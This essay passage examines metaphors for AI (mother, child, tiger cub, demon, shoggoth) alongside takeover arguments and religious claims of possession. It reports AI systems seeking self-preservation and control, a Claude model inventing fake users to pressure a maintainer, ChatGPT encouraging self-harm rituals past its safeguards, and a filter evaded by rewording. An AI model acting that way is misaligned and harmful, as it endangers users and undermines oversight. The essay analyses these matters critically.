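Geoffrey Hinton starts from roughly the same question as Askell's about the clever 15-year-old. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI. As Egan reports in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton expects any smart AI system to develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control.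 He thinks companies that hope to keep such systems submissive will fail, because the systems will be much smarter than people and could get their way as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy.

Hinton therefore looked for a case of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing", and the only one he knows of is a mother and her baby. He told Zhao (2025) that evolution put enormous effort into the maternal instinct, so that a mother cannot tolerate the sound of her baby crying. An AI system that felt this way about people would protect them. Hinton argues that most AI mothers would not delete this instinct even if they could, because they would not want the baby to die.

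The maternal idea reverses the roles in Turing and De Kai, because people become the children. Hinton has also compared AI to a tiger cub, as Rogelberg (2025) notes in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*. He has kept the maternal idea in the news, repeating it in New York in the spring of 2026. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports a dispute that followed over whether AI is a new kind of being or a tool for prediction. In October, ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) was still introducing readers to AI as the mother of a helpless baby.

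Hinton admits that he does not know how engineers could build such an instinct. Evolution had a very long time to develop it, and human babies carry their mothers' genes, which has no obvious parallel in a machine. "Controlled" also seems too strong a word for a baby's influence over its mother. A baby's crying gets it fed and picked up, but the mother decides where it lives and when it goes to bed. Under Hinton's plan, people would have a similarly limited say over their own lives, though they might live comfortably.

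Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher and friend of Hinton's, told Egan that this was the wrong way to frame it and that no human should be asked to give up their dignity. She rejects family images more generally. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that, on a panel with Hinton a year later, she said "AI is a tool" and asked for "science, not science fiction". Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, favours collaborative relationships between people and AI over treating AI as a mother or a servant.

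Hinton's plan also conflicts with Anthropic's. TechCentral.ie quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". Askell and Carlsmith want people to remain able to correct Claude and, if necessary, stop it. The disagreement is about whether people can keep that power over systems much smarter than themselves. Hinton's plan gives up something valuable if they can, but if they can't, it gives up nothing, and what the systems care about will matter more than any off switch.

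Until Hinton's proposal, mothers were rare in this literature. Bory (2024), in *Bambini artificiali*, a critical history of the child metaphor, draws on the scholars Teresa Heffernan and Katherine Hayles, who have pointed out that mothers are regularly missing when people imagine AI. Turing compared making thinking machines to having children, and suggested that in both cases people only provide homes for souls that God creates. Heffernan disputes much of this reasoning, including the theology. Bory connects the missing mothers with male dominance of the field and with neglect of women's work in the history of computing. O'Gieblyn, in *The Reversed Parent-Child Dynamic Between AI Creators and Their Machines*, says that about 70 per cent of AI researchers are men. She recalls a friend asking whether the whole field existed because men envied women's ability to create life. She says the answer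 was obviously yes, but that claim seems hard to verify.

The practical part of the objection is that someone who pictures a father producing a child from a program and a course of lessons is likely to overrate design and underrate everything else that goes into bringing up a child. Bory similarly complains that Turing's notebook leaves out a child's body, feelings and relationships, and observes that Turing was never a father. This is a little unfair to Turing, who allowed for inherited structure and for experience outside lessons, and offered the notebook only as a presumption.

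A defender of the metaphor can reply that it doesn't require fathers. Future Perfect's *Claude has an 80-page "soul document"* (2026) remarks that if chatbots had mothers, Claude's would be Askell. But one woman in that role doesn't change who works in the field, and Hinton's version may make matters worse. TechCentral.ie calls it sexist, whatever Hinton intended, because it assumes that care is feminine. The better reply is to talk about parents or guardians of either sex. Hinton's argument would lose very little, because many fathers can't bear a baby's crying either.

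### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The best-known person to treat a language model as a child was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer. In 2022, while testing the company's model LaMDA for bias and discrimination, he became convinced that it was sentient. He told the *Washington Post* that if he had not known it was a computer program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. Google denied that LaMDA was sentient, suspended him for breaching confidentiality and later dismissed him.

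Before he lost access to his work account, Lemoine wrote to his colleagues, but nobody answered. According to Bory, he described LaMDA as a sweet kid who only wanted to make the world better, and asked them to take good care of it while he was away. He also said that his belief in LaMDA's sentience came from his faith rather than his work as a programmer.

In March 2023, a few weeks after the *New York Times* published Sydney's declarations of love, Lemoine gave an interview to Fox News. He now called AI the most powerful technology since the atomic bomb. He still called it a child, and added that any child could grow up to be a bad person and do bad things.

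Lemoine's first remark was about LaMDA and his second was about AI in general, so he had not necessarily changed his mind about LaMDA. The image of a child fits both the sweet kid and the possible villain, because children grow up and nobody can be sure how they will turn out. Unlike the possessed newborn, whose innocence is false from the start, Lemoine's child is innocent but may become dangerous, which gives the people around it reason both to care for it and to fear it.

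Bory objects mainly to this timetable. In his view, the child image makes AI seem innocent and therefore harmless now, and shifts the fear to its future. Meanwhile, AI systems already affect who gets a loan or insurance, and they can discriminate. He sees the same pattern in how people received ChatGPT. More than 57 million people tried it in under two months, and many enjoyed catching it out and laughing at its mistakes, as if it were a silly child. He argues that this suited OpenAI, because people got used to the product without fearing it and helped improve it without pay.

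De Kai offers the best reply, because he says AI is already influential: "Right now. Not 10 years from now". In his version, the children are already among the most powerful members of society, so their upbringing is urgent. (He says Cambridge Analytica swung elections by targeting voters, which is much disputed, but his argument doesn't depend on it.) Real parents don't think small children are harmless either, and they lock up the medicines. So the objection works better against Lemoine's picture of AI as a sweet kid than against the metaphor in general. Bory concedes that people need metaphors like this one to make sense of AI. He bases his argument on a close reading of texts and events, and did not measure whether people who think of AI as a child worry less about present harms.

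His other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that talk of good parenting suggests enough care will bring AI into line with society's norms, when there is no single set of norms to bring it up in. Askell and Carlsmith say that they don't mean a fixed set of correct values, and they expect to revise their document. But a small number of people at one company are still choosing the system's character. Parents have that kind of freedom with their own children, but it is much less clear that a company should have it with a system that vast numbers of people will use.

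### Parent or manufacturer

The choice of image also matters when something goes wrong, such as when a chatbot gives advice that injures somebody. In English and American common law, parents are not automatically liable for what their children do. The injured person generally has to show that the parents were careless, for instance in supervising the child. Some places are stricter, such as France, where parents can be liable even if they did nothing wrong. Once children grow up, they are legally responsible for their own actions.

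A manufacturer usually has less legal protection. In many countries it must pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, even if it took reasonable care. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. American law is less settled, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a 14-year-old user.

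The child image would therefore tend to help developers in court. A company could argue that it had trained the model as carefully as a good parent raises a child, and that the model's nature or the people it interacted with were to blame. Microsoft came close to this argument when it blamed a group of hostile users for Tay's behavior. If users are parents too, as De Kai holds, some of the blame might pass to them. And an AI system treated as an adult would be liable for its own conduct but would have no money to pay damages.

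Defenders of the child image can fairly say that they mean moral duties, which go further than liability. A manufacturer can often limit its obligations to making a safe product, issuing warnings and recalling it if necessary. Parents have to keep paying attention for years. They also owe something to the child, whereas a manufacturer owes nothing to a toaster, and this difference would matter if AI systems turned out to have interests of their own. Askell and Carlsmith are uncertain whether Claude has any moral status and say that they care about its wellbeing partly for its own sake.

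Upbringing can guide how developers train a model while product law decides who pays if they fail. The two ideas conflict if a company blames a failure on the model's own bad character, an excuse that is sometimes available to a careful parent but not to a manufacturer.

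## The view that the frightening images are fair warnings

Hinton, who hopes AI systems can learn to care for people as a mother does, also compares them to tigers and aliens. He uses these images figuratively to warn that people could build something more capable than themselves and lose control of it. Other researchers and executives use different images for the same danger. Each image comes with its own argument, and some arguments are much better than others.

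### The demon, the tiger cub and the mask

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made the image of AI as a demon famous at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014. When an audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI, he replied that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. HotHardware's *Could It Be SATAN?!* quotes him comparing the development of AI to "summoning the demon". He said that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and holy water is "sure he can control the demon", but it doesn't work out.

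The summoner in these stories takes precautions and trusts them, but he can't find out whether they work until the demon is in the room. This is a reasonable worry about any safeguard that nobody can test in advance. The rest of the image explains less. A demon is evil before anyone summons it, whereas an AI system has no aims before training, so people who accept the image have to assume malice without an explanation for it. Musk, who compared developing AI to summoning a demon, co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and started another AI company, xAI, in 2023, so his comparison now applies to him too.

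In April 2025, Geoffrey Hinton compared AI to a really cute tiger cub, which he told CBS News was "the best way to understand it emotionally" (*"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*). He said the cub's owner should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. The cub has no malice now, but its good behaviour is no evidence of how it will behave as an adult, and the owner has to show that keeping it is safe.

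The tiger cub image is roughly the child image without the assumption that a good upbringing works. Comparing AI to a tiger cub has two weak points. People know what cubs become because they have seen many adult tigers, but nobody has seen a fully grown AI. A tiger's nature also comes mostly from its species, so a tiger raised by hand can still kill its keeper. An AI system gets its character largely from training, which is why De Kai and Askell think upbringing matters.

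The shoggoth, Lovecraft's shapeless monster, became a picture of how developers train language models. According to the online textbook RLHF Book, the Twitter user @TetraspaceWest drew two of them in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT launched. The first represents the language model GPT-3 after pre-training. The second holds up a tiny smiley-face mask on one tentacle and represents GPT-3 after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings to adjust the model. In February 2023 another user, @anthrupad, drew a version that labelled each stage of training. The monster stands for pre-training, a small human face for further training on examples, and the smiley for RLHF, the "cherry on top".

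The drawing spread quickly inside the industry. Roose saw it on the laptop of an AI executive, who called it "the most important meme in A.I.", according to the extract from Roose's article in Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023). *What is a shoggoth?*, a short online explainer, gives the argument that human-like behaviour is a mask over "a profoundly alien intelligence". If so, we can learn little about the underlying system from a chatbot's politeness.

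The drawing gets the proportions of training about right, since pre-training uses far more data than the later stages. But it also shows a single creature behind the mask, and there may be no such creature. After pre-training alone, a model can continue a text in the voice of an honest person or a swindler, and neither voice is obviously the real one.

The shoggoth may not be so alien either. In Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, an older race breeds the shoggoths as labourers and they rebel, which is close to the plot of *R.U.R.* In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, Farrell and Shalizi call AI a familiar-looking monster and describe markets and bureaucracies as its older cousins. Markets and bureaucracies are also huge, impersonal and hard for any one person to understand, and people have spent centuries restraining them, with mixed results.

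The plainest and most accurate of these images is of AI as something grown. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. The second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and the online *Resources for Chapter 2* contrast AI with "traditional handcrafted software". Since nobody writes a model's weights by hand, engineers cannot simply write in the aims they want. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's central claim is that AI companies are trying to build something smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth.

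De Kai starts from the same fact and concludes that people should be better parents to AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody knows how to parent an AI successfully. The usual illustration is evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants, partly by making sex pleasant. People then invented contraception. In the same way, training might reward one thing and produce a system that pursues another. The parallel is imperfect because developers, unlike evolution, can watch a model during training and change course. How much this helps depends on whether they can recognise a wrong aim.

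### The argument they share

With the imagery removed, most of these warnings rest on three steps:

1. AI systems will keep getting more capable, and they will not stop at the human level.
2. Developers cannot choose a system's aims precisely, so a very capable system may pursue something nobody intended.
3. People can correct or stop such a system only while it is weaker than they are, so they have to act early.

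The table shows which step each image helps to justify and what a person who uses the image has to assume.

| Image | Step it supports | What it leaves to assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Demon | Acting early: the summoner learns too late that his precautions have failed | That AI will be powerful, and hostile from the start |
| Tiger cub | Acting early: the owner has a choice only while the cub is small | That AI will grow up, and that training won't change its nature |
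| Shoggoth | Imprecise aims: friendly training covers something nobody designed | That one creature with aims of its own lies under the mask |
| "Grown, not crafted" | Imprecise aims: engineers control the process but not the result | That what they grow will become powerful enough to be dangerous |

None of the four gives any reason to believe the first step. Three of them also make it easy to miss the assumption that AI will want things, because demons, tigers and shoggoths all do, but a computer program might not. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject by MIRI staff including Yudkowsky and Soares, argues separately that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than people at everything, is very likely to behave as if it had goals. One reason to expect this is that companies want systems that can finish long tasks on their own, and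 to do that a system has to keep working towards something when it meets an obstacle.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that their critics in AI safety have no standard argument or single text to respond to. They run an AI company, Mechanize, and so have an interest in the outcome, but the complaint is partly fair. People who accept all three steps still disagree widely about how likely disaster is, and a metaphor makes that disagreement easy to overlook.

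### What the warners said in late 2026

Paul Christiano gave the fullest recent statement of the argument in the Hinton Lectures, a public series that Hinton hosts, in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026. Christiano helped develop RLHF, the method that the smiley mask stands for, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began with what he called the most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would have as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

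Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, he said in an interview that the risk over the next year was nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was speaking for himself, not the board.

Christiano relied on recent progress to argue that AI is growing more capable. Scott (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reports his view that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than had been made in the previous decade. Christiano asked what would happen if machine learning research sped up in the same way, so that AI systems began to improve their successors. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing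 power, and that the current pace cannot last forever. But he saw no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years. Bensinger and colleagues make a related point about the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. Much of this is extrapolation, but it is now harder to argue that AI will stop at the human level than that it will go further.

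In *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026), Hinton said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are two very different things. RLHF teaches a model to give answers that people like, which is not the same as giving it the goals they intended. Both Hinton and Christiano, one of its inventors, called the method a temporary band-aid. Christiano gave the example of a Claude model that invented fake users to pressure a software maintainer during a British government test.

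Hinton compared people who supervise a much smarter system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". People are also the children in his proposal for an AI mother, but this adult, unlike a mother, has no reason to love the child. The comparison leaves out help the child might have, such as other AI systems that check the adult's work. Christiano expects people to need such help soon because large parts of AI development will be too hard for them to follow. He warns, however, that the systems doing the checking could also hide things.

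Hinton's own estimates of the risk have varied a lot. In 2024 he said he thought the existential threat was above 50 per cent. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports that in 2025 he put the chance of AI taking control at 10 to 20 per cent and called this a "wild guess". In October 2026 he told a Spanish newspaper that he was not a "doomer" and that there was a 1 per cent chance AI would destroy us, according to Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*. AI could take control without causing extinction, so the figures don't flatly contradict one another, but none of them is firm enough to rely on.

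Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has dismissed the 10 to 20 per cent figure as "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that you wouldn't get on a bus if somebody told you it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. This is a good answer, because a danger can be worth avoiding even if nobody can measure it exactly. However, people can't individually opt out of an AI takeover the way a passenger can wait for the next bus, so the decision has to be collective.

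### The case for vividness

Christiano told his audience not to treat the danger "as an abstract discussion". People who defend frightening stories think the public will do that, or ignore the danger altogether, unless somebody gives them something to picture. In *The case for Terminator analogies* (Slow Boring, 2022), the journalist Matthew Yglesias points out that most people will never read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, which he admits he only skimmed himself. But many have seen *The Terminator*, in which a military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity.

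The best historical example comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the 1990s a few scientists wanted support for work on asteroids that might hit the Earth. The films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew wide attention at about the right time, politicians of both American parties backed the work, and the scientists have since completed much of it.

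The asteroid case is only limited evidence that vivid stories help. A comet had recently hit Jupiter, so people had a real collision in the news to think about as well as the two fictional ones. No industry makes money from asteroids, so no companies lobbied against the work. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other catastrophic risks. Experiments with alarming texts are better evidence than one favourable case.

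### Warners who dislike the monsters

Critics often say that such images distract the public from present harms. Some of the people who worry most about catastrophic risk object for a different reason: the images make the risk sound like fiction. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that stories of robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk, because people who think of those stories find the idea ridiculous. In 2018 Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He said that nobody sensible was suggesting computers would spontaneously turn malicious.

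Skluug's answer is that Skynet acts in self-defence, not out of hatred. In *Terminator 2* its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it launches missiles at Russia because the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. This is close to what researchers fear. Under an idea they call instrumental convergence, a system will usually achieve more of its aim, whatever that is, if it stays switched on and nobody gets in its way. Hinton made the same argument without using the film in November 2026. He told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that a superintelligent AI "could easily get rid of us" if it saw people as an obstacle.

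Skluug also thinks that denying the resemblance backfires, because an audience will be confused or suspicious if a speaker says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines killing everyone. This seems right about Skynet, and Yglesias sensibly suggests keeping the off-screen nuclear war and dropping the androids with shotguns. The film still misleads in one respect, as skluug concedes, because its humans put up a fairly even fight, which they could not expect against a superintelligence.

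Piper and Yudkowsky have a stronger case against Musk's image of AI as a demon. Demons are malicious by definition, so the image suggests that AI will spontaneously turn evil, which Yudkowsky says nobody is predicting.

Piper and Yudkowsky made these remarks before ChatGPT, when the fear of sounding like a film was probably more justified. Hinton observed in October 2026 that people had recently dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents talking to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened". People who warn about AI lose less credibility by sounding like fiction once real systems have done some of what the fiction describes.

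Warnings can also be vivid without monsters. Christiano told his audience that the most likely cause of death for most of them was an AI accident. Although Christiano used no metaphor, Wells still exaggerated his view in the article's subtitle, "AI will probably kill most of us", which is stronger than anything Christiano is quoted as saying. Christiano had given a takeover about even odds if AI advanced at the fastest pace, and said that many people would be reasonably likely to die if it happened.

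### Raise it, cage it or do not build it

The choice of image matters most when people move from the warning to the remedy. Someone who thinks of AI as a dangerous child will want to raise it better, someone who thinks of it as a tiger will want to contain it securely, and someone who thinks of it as a demon will think the only safe policy is never to build it.

Hinton has lent support to all three remedies within a few weeks. In October 2026 he said that humanity was "toast" unless people taught AI to care about them, as IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports. This is his maternal proposal again, which amounts to raising the AI well. Constantin also describes an open letter that Hinton and about 400 other scientists signed that month. They want a global organisation to write rules for containing AI models with hacking skills and to keep a register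 of containment failures. In November TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* quoted him wondering whether people should ever have developed AI.

These positions are more consistent than they look, because the slower development Hinton wants would leave more time to work out both how to contain a system and how to make it care. But the remedies depend on different beliefs. Containment is enough only if it holds against something much smarter than its builders, and Hinton doubts that it would. For good upbringing to be enough, developers must be able to tell real affection from a convincing imitation, a difficulty that the shoggoth's mask represents.

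Other people who use frightening images propose remedies that fit them less closely. In the same answer in which he mentioned the demon, Musk said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, as Silicon Republic reported. Oversight would allow the work he likened to summoning a demon to continue under inspection. Christiano wants AI companies to pause improvements to their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. He worries that a company might slow down for safety while a rival gets ahead using stolen methods. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will help to solve the problem.

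Yudkowsky and Soares hold most firmly that nobody should build it. Bensinger and colleagues believe that governments can still avert catastrophe with a "sufficiently aggressive policy response". A related remedy is to send the bad newborn back, which people propose when they wish they had never had the child. This is much harder than not building the AI in the first place. A company can delete a model that exists only on its own machines, but nobody can collect every copy of the weights once other people have downloaded them. Even after a model is deleted, people still know how to make another.

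## The view that AI is possessed

Elon Musk compared AI to a demon as a figure of speech, but some religious believers use the word literally. They think that spirits exist, that some are hostile to people, and that these may be speaking through chatbots. Anyone who doesn't believe in spirits will reject the first claim, but many people do believe in them. Gallup found in 2023 that 58 per cent of American adults believed in the devil, so it is worth asking whether the conclusion about chatbots follows from the first two claims.

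### From spirits to chatbots

The argument starts from an old Christian teaching, described by the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, that angels and demons are minds without bodies. Christians therefore had a category for bodiless intelligence long before computers. Anglican Ink's *Demonic possession and artificial intelligence* (2025) grew out of a seminar on Aquinas and AI, after readers noticed that an earlier essay on angels contained little about demons.

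Believers add that spirits can reach people through objects, as many Christians have said of idols and Ouija boards. Mere Orthodoxy's *AI and the Forces of Darkness* quotes the writer Paul Kingsnorth, who says a spirit would choose technology because demons want to draw people away from God and technology is the best way to get our attention. Al-Sibai's *More and More Christians Say AI Is Demonic* quotes a broader version from the English pastor Tim Suffield: "If the air is full of demons who hate you, why wouldn't AI be?"

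Suffield's question gives no reason to suspect AI more than a household appliance. Kingsnorth gives a reason, but it applies equally well to television. Unlike either, chatbots reply to people. If a machine has no soul, as most Christians would say, then the "I" in its sentences refers either to nobody or to someone other than the machine.

The conservative writer John Daniel Davidson develops this idea in *Hell Is Empty and All the Bots Are Here* (Davidson, 2024), an excerpt from his book *Pagan America*. He begins with the apkallu of Mesopotamian myth, divine advisers who gave kings forbidden knowledge of metallurgy and astrology. In his view, pagan gods always offered technology in exchange for worship, and AI companies that talk of "creating god" are repeating the bargain. He suggests that AI may be "a portal" for some other mind, rather than a tool or a conscious being. His evidence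 includes Sydney, in which he senses "a lurking malevolence", and chatbots that have called themselves fallen angels. In 2024 he still allowed that the demonic element might lie only in how these systems operate.

The main difficulty with this view is that a chatbot's words already have a cause. Software picks each word from the model's probabilities, usually with the help of a random number. That number normally comes from a formula, so in principle engineers who rerun the model with the same starting number and settings will get the same text. A believer could say that a spirit influences the pick, much as the apostles trusted God to decide when they cast lots to replace Judas, but the arithmetic already accounts for the text without one. A believer could also place the demon further back, in the minds of the people who wrote the training data. Nobody can disprove that, but it would make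 a chatbot possessed only in the sense that a wicked book is.

Pagans have a different objection. Patheos' *Are There Spirits In AI?* complains that Rod Dreher, another Christian author who suspects demons, assumes every spirit must serve either God or the Devil. It argues that spirits may have many allegiances and advises, "Never send a monotheist to do a polytheist's job." On this view, someone certain that a spirit was present would still need a further reason to call it a demon.

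### The "self-portrait" of July 2026

Davidson had stopped hedging by 4 July 2026. Raw Story's *Terrified right-wingers convinced new AI model is a ‘demon’* (2026) reports that he responded to a video that day by writing on X, "I'm sorry but this is a demon". The model was Anthropic's Claude Fable, presumably Fable 5, which the company had released to the public about a month earlier, according to Techdirt.

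An X user called VOID asked the model to show "its maximally expressive form" and presented the result as the model's self-portrait. Gold pixels move on a black screen while a low, rasping voice speaks. The voice says that it has no body and that, if it had to choose a shape, it would be "a star made of asterisks, all rays, no center", and it ends with "I was never not here."

Davidson argued that any properly instructed Christian adult of any earlier era would have recognised this at once as a demon, and that ancient pagans would have recognised it as a spirit. He may well be right about how they would have reacted, but they would probably have said the same of a radio. People have also often been wrong when they were sure they recognised a spirit, as Michael Cleary was when he took his wife for a fairy.

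VOID's request for maximum expression also largely explains why the video is theatrical. Claude's logo is a burst of rays that looks much like an asterisk, so the strangest line in the video may just describe the logo. Raw Story quotes only that one request from VOID, but a longer conversation or several attempts could have come before it.

### A ritual for Molech

A year earlier, ChatGPT had given answers that looked much more like devil worship. A man heard a television show mention Molech, a Canaanite god associated with child sacrifice, and asked ChatGPT about the god. The answers alarmed the man, and he contacted The Atlantic. In *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship* (2025), the journalist Lila Shroff reports that she and two colleagues got similar results in separate chats, on both free and paid versions.

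The conversations with ChatGPT began with innocent questions, such as a request to learn more about Molech. ChatGPT later devised ceremonies, some of which involved self-harm, and a days-long fasting rite called "The Gate of the Devourer". It wrote an invocation that ended "Hail Satan" and offered a printable PDF with an altar layout. When one journalist remarked that ChatGPT would make a good cult leader, it offered her a "Ritual of Discernment" so that she would never blindly follow any voice, including its own.

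Shroff attributed the chatbot's responses to its training and design rather than to spirits. OpenAI had trained the model on much of the text on the internet, presumably including demonic material, and the product seemed designed to keep people talking by encouraging them. When she asked directly for instructions to hurt herself, it referred her to a crisis line, but its safeguards failed when the same subject came up inside a ritual. *Wired* later suggested that some of the language came from a modern source, the war game Warhammer 40,000, which has a planet called Molech.

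OpenAI declined Shroff's request for an interview, but Slashdot's *ChatGPT Gives Instructions for Dangerous Pagan Rituals and Devil Worship* says the company told the magazine it was working on the problem. Slashdot's readers compared the story to the panic of the 1980s, when Americans feared that heavy metal and Dungeons & Dragons were leading children to Satan. One reader pointed out that books about rituals, unlike ChatGPT, don't usually urge you to try them. The danger in the Molech conversations was ChatGPT's encouragement, which would have been just as bad in a conversation about extreme dieting.

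Cooperman (2025) concludes in *AI’s Ethics Are Evolving…into Satanic Blood Rituals* that people give their inventions too much credit and avoid acting responsibly until it is too late.

### What people hear in a chatbot

Several features of chatbots make possession seem plausible to someone who already believes in spirits. The most obvious is their fluent use of the first person, which comes from training text in which nearly every "I" referred to a human.

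Chatbots also tend to go along with whatever the user suggests. In 2023 Dreher investigated a video in which a father described his son's conversation with a chatbot. According to RealClearReligion's *Is AI Demonic?* (2025), the son asked the chatbot whether it was a disembodied spirit, and it eventually told him that it was a demon, that its father was Satan, and that he shouldn't worry because it was a nice demon. The son had brought up the idea of a spirit himself. Davidson likewise describes the fantasies of Sydney's "shadow-self" without mentioning that Roose had introduced the idea.

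Users find sudden changes of tone harder to explain. In the summer of 2026, people on Reddit found that they could get bizarre replies from Claude Opus 5 by sending an unfinished message, such as "see the below" followed by a dash. Luke's *What Claude saw below* describes answers to questions nobody had asked and reflections on the model's own identity. Such shifts have technical causes, but someone who sees only the screen may feel that another speaker has taken over.

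A company's safety filters can have the same effect. The Christian author Zack Duncan noticed that Microsoft's image generator gave him oddly cartoonish pictures whenever he asked for scenes of Satan's defeat, and he wondered whether the AI was protecting Satan's reputation. Al-Sibai thinks it more likely that a filter reacted to the word "Satan", because Duncan got around the problem by rewording his requests. Users can't see these filters, and companies could prevent some of the suspicion by telling them when a filter has changed a result.

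### Hoaxes, ghost stories and sales talk

Not everyone who talks about demons in machines believes in them, and it can be hard to tell who does. The media scholar Shira Chess, who compared AI to a haunted cabinet in an essay in The MIT Press Reader, recounts how Kevin Mannis advertised the cabinet on eBay in June 2003. He claimed that a Holocaust survivor had trapped a dybbuk, a malicious spirit from Jewish folklore, inside it, that his own mother had suffered a stroke after he bought it, and that he needed someone to take it. The story led to a Hollywood film, and the cabinet ended up in a haunted museum in Las Vegas. In 2021 Mannis admitted that the story had been a creative writing project, but he still talks about the bad luck he has had since confessing.

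The seller wanted a buyer and the museum wants visitors, but some of the fear was evidently real. The story of Loab has the same mixture. Loab is a sinister woman with reddened cheeks who appeared in pictures that the artist Steph Maj Swanson made with an AI image generator in 2022, when she asked it for the opposite of her prompts. When Swanson combined these pictures with others, the woman kept reappearing, often in gruesome scenes. Swanson named the woman and described the experiment online rather like a ghost story, but she didn't identify the generator, so other people could not repeat it.

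Loab's persistence, which Davidson counts as a sign of the demonic, is less surprising given that Swanson kept feeding pictures of her back into the system. Chess calls Loab an "egregore", an occult term for a being that a group's shared thoughts bring into existence. Apart from the magic, the term describes an image generator quite well, because the generator draws on pictures by a vast number of people, including their pictures of frightening women.

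AI developers have encouraged supernatural talk too. Chess cites a 1977 conference where Marvin Minsky and three colleagues began a history of the field with Hephaestus and the golem, and joked that several AI scientists traced their ancestry to the rabbi of Prague. More recently, one start-up handed out flyers announcing that "the messenger of the gods" was available. A few people have seriously combined technology and ritual. In 1990 Don Webb, a priest of the Temple of Set, wrote a rite in which computer users invoke XaTuring, a worm-like god of the internet, and ask it for favours in return for giving machines intelligence.

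Chess suspects that much of the industry's talk of godlike AI is meant to impress investors. She also calls AI with general human abilities a fiction, a claim that has become much harder to defend since she made it. She could still be right about the sales talk, since a company can use religious language to exaggerate what a working machine can do.

*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) describes a slide from Anthropic, the company that made Davidson's "demon". The slide, revealed during litigation, summed up the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) dates the slide to 2023. Amodei has since denied that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI and says that democratic processes should govern it. The slide may have been partly a joke. But believers did not invent the idea that Silicon Valley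 is trying to build a god, and it is a little unfair to laugh at them for taking it seriously.

### Believers who look to people instead

The best-known religious statement on AI is the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter of Catholic teaching on "safeguarding the human person" in the age of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. The anniversary links AI to factories and wages, which people own and can regulate.

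On 30 October 2026 the Pope told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. In his view, many of the ethical principles are already known, and the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to apply them.

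He was talking about legal persons, but his point also applies to demons. If a demon wrote the rites for Molech, OpenAI is less to blame for them, just as the toy company was blameless in the first *Child's Play*. Davidson would answer that he doesn't excuse the makers, because they let the demons in. His version still assigns some guilt to people, but it gives nobody a reason to check the training data or repair the safeguards.

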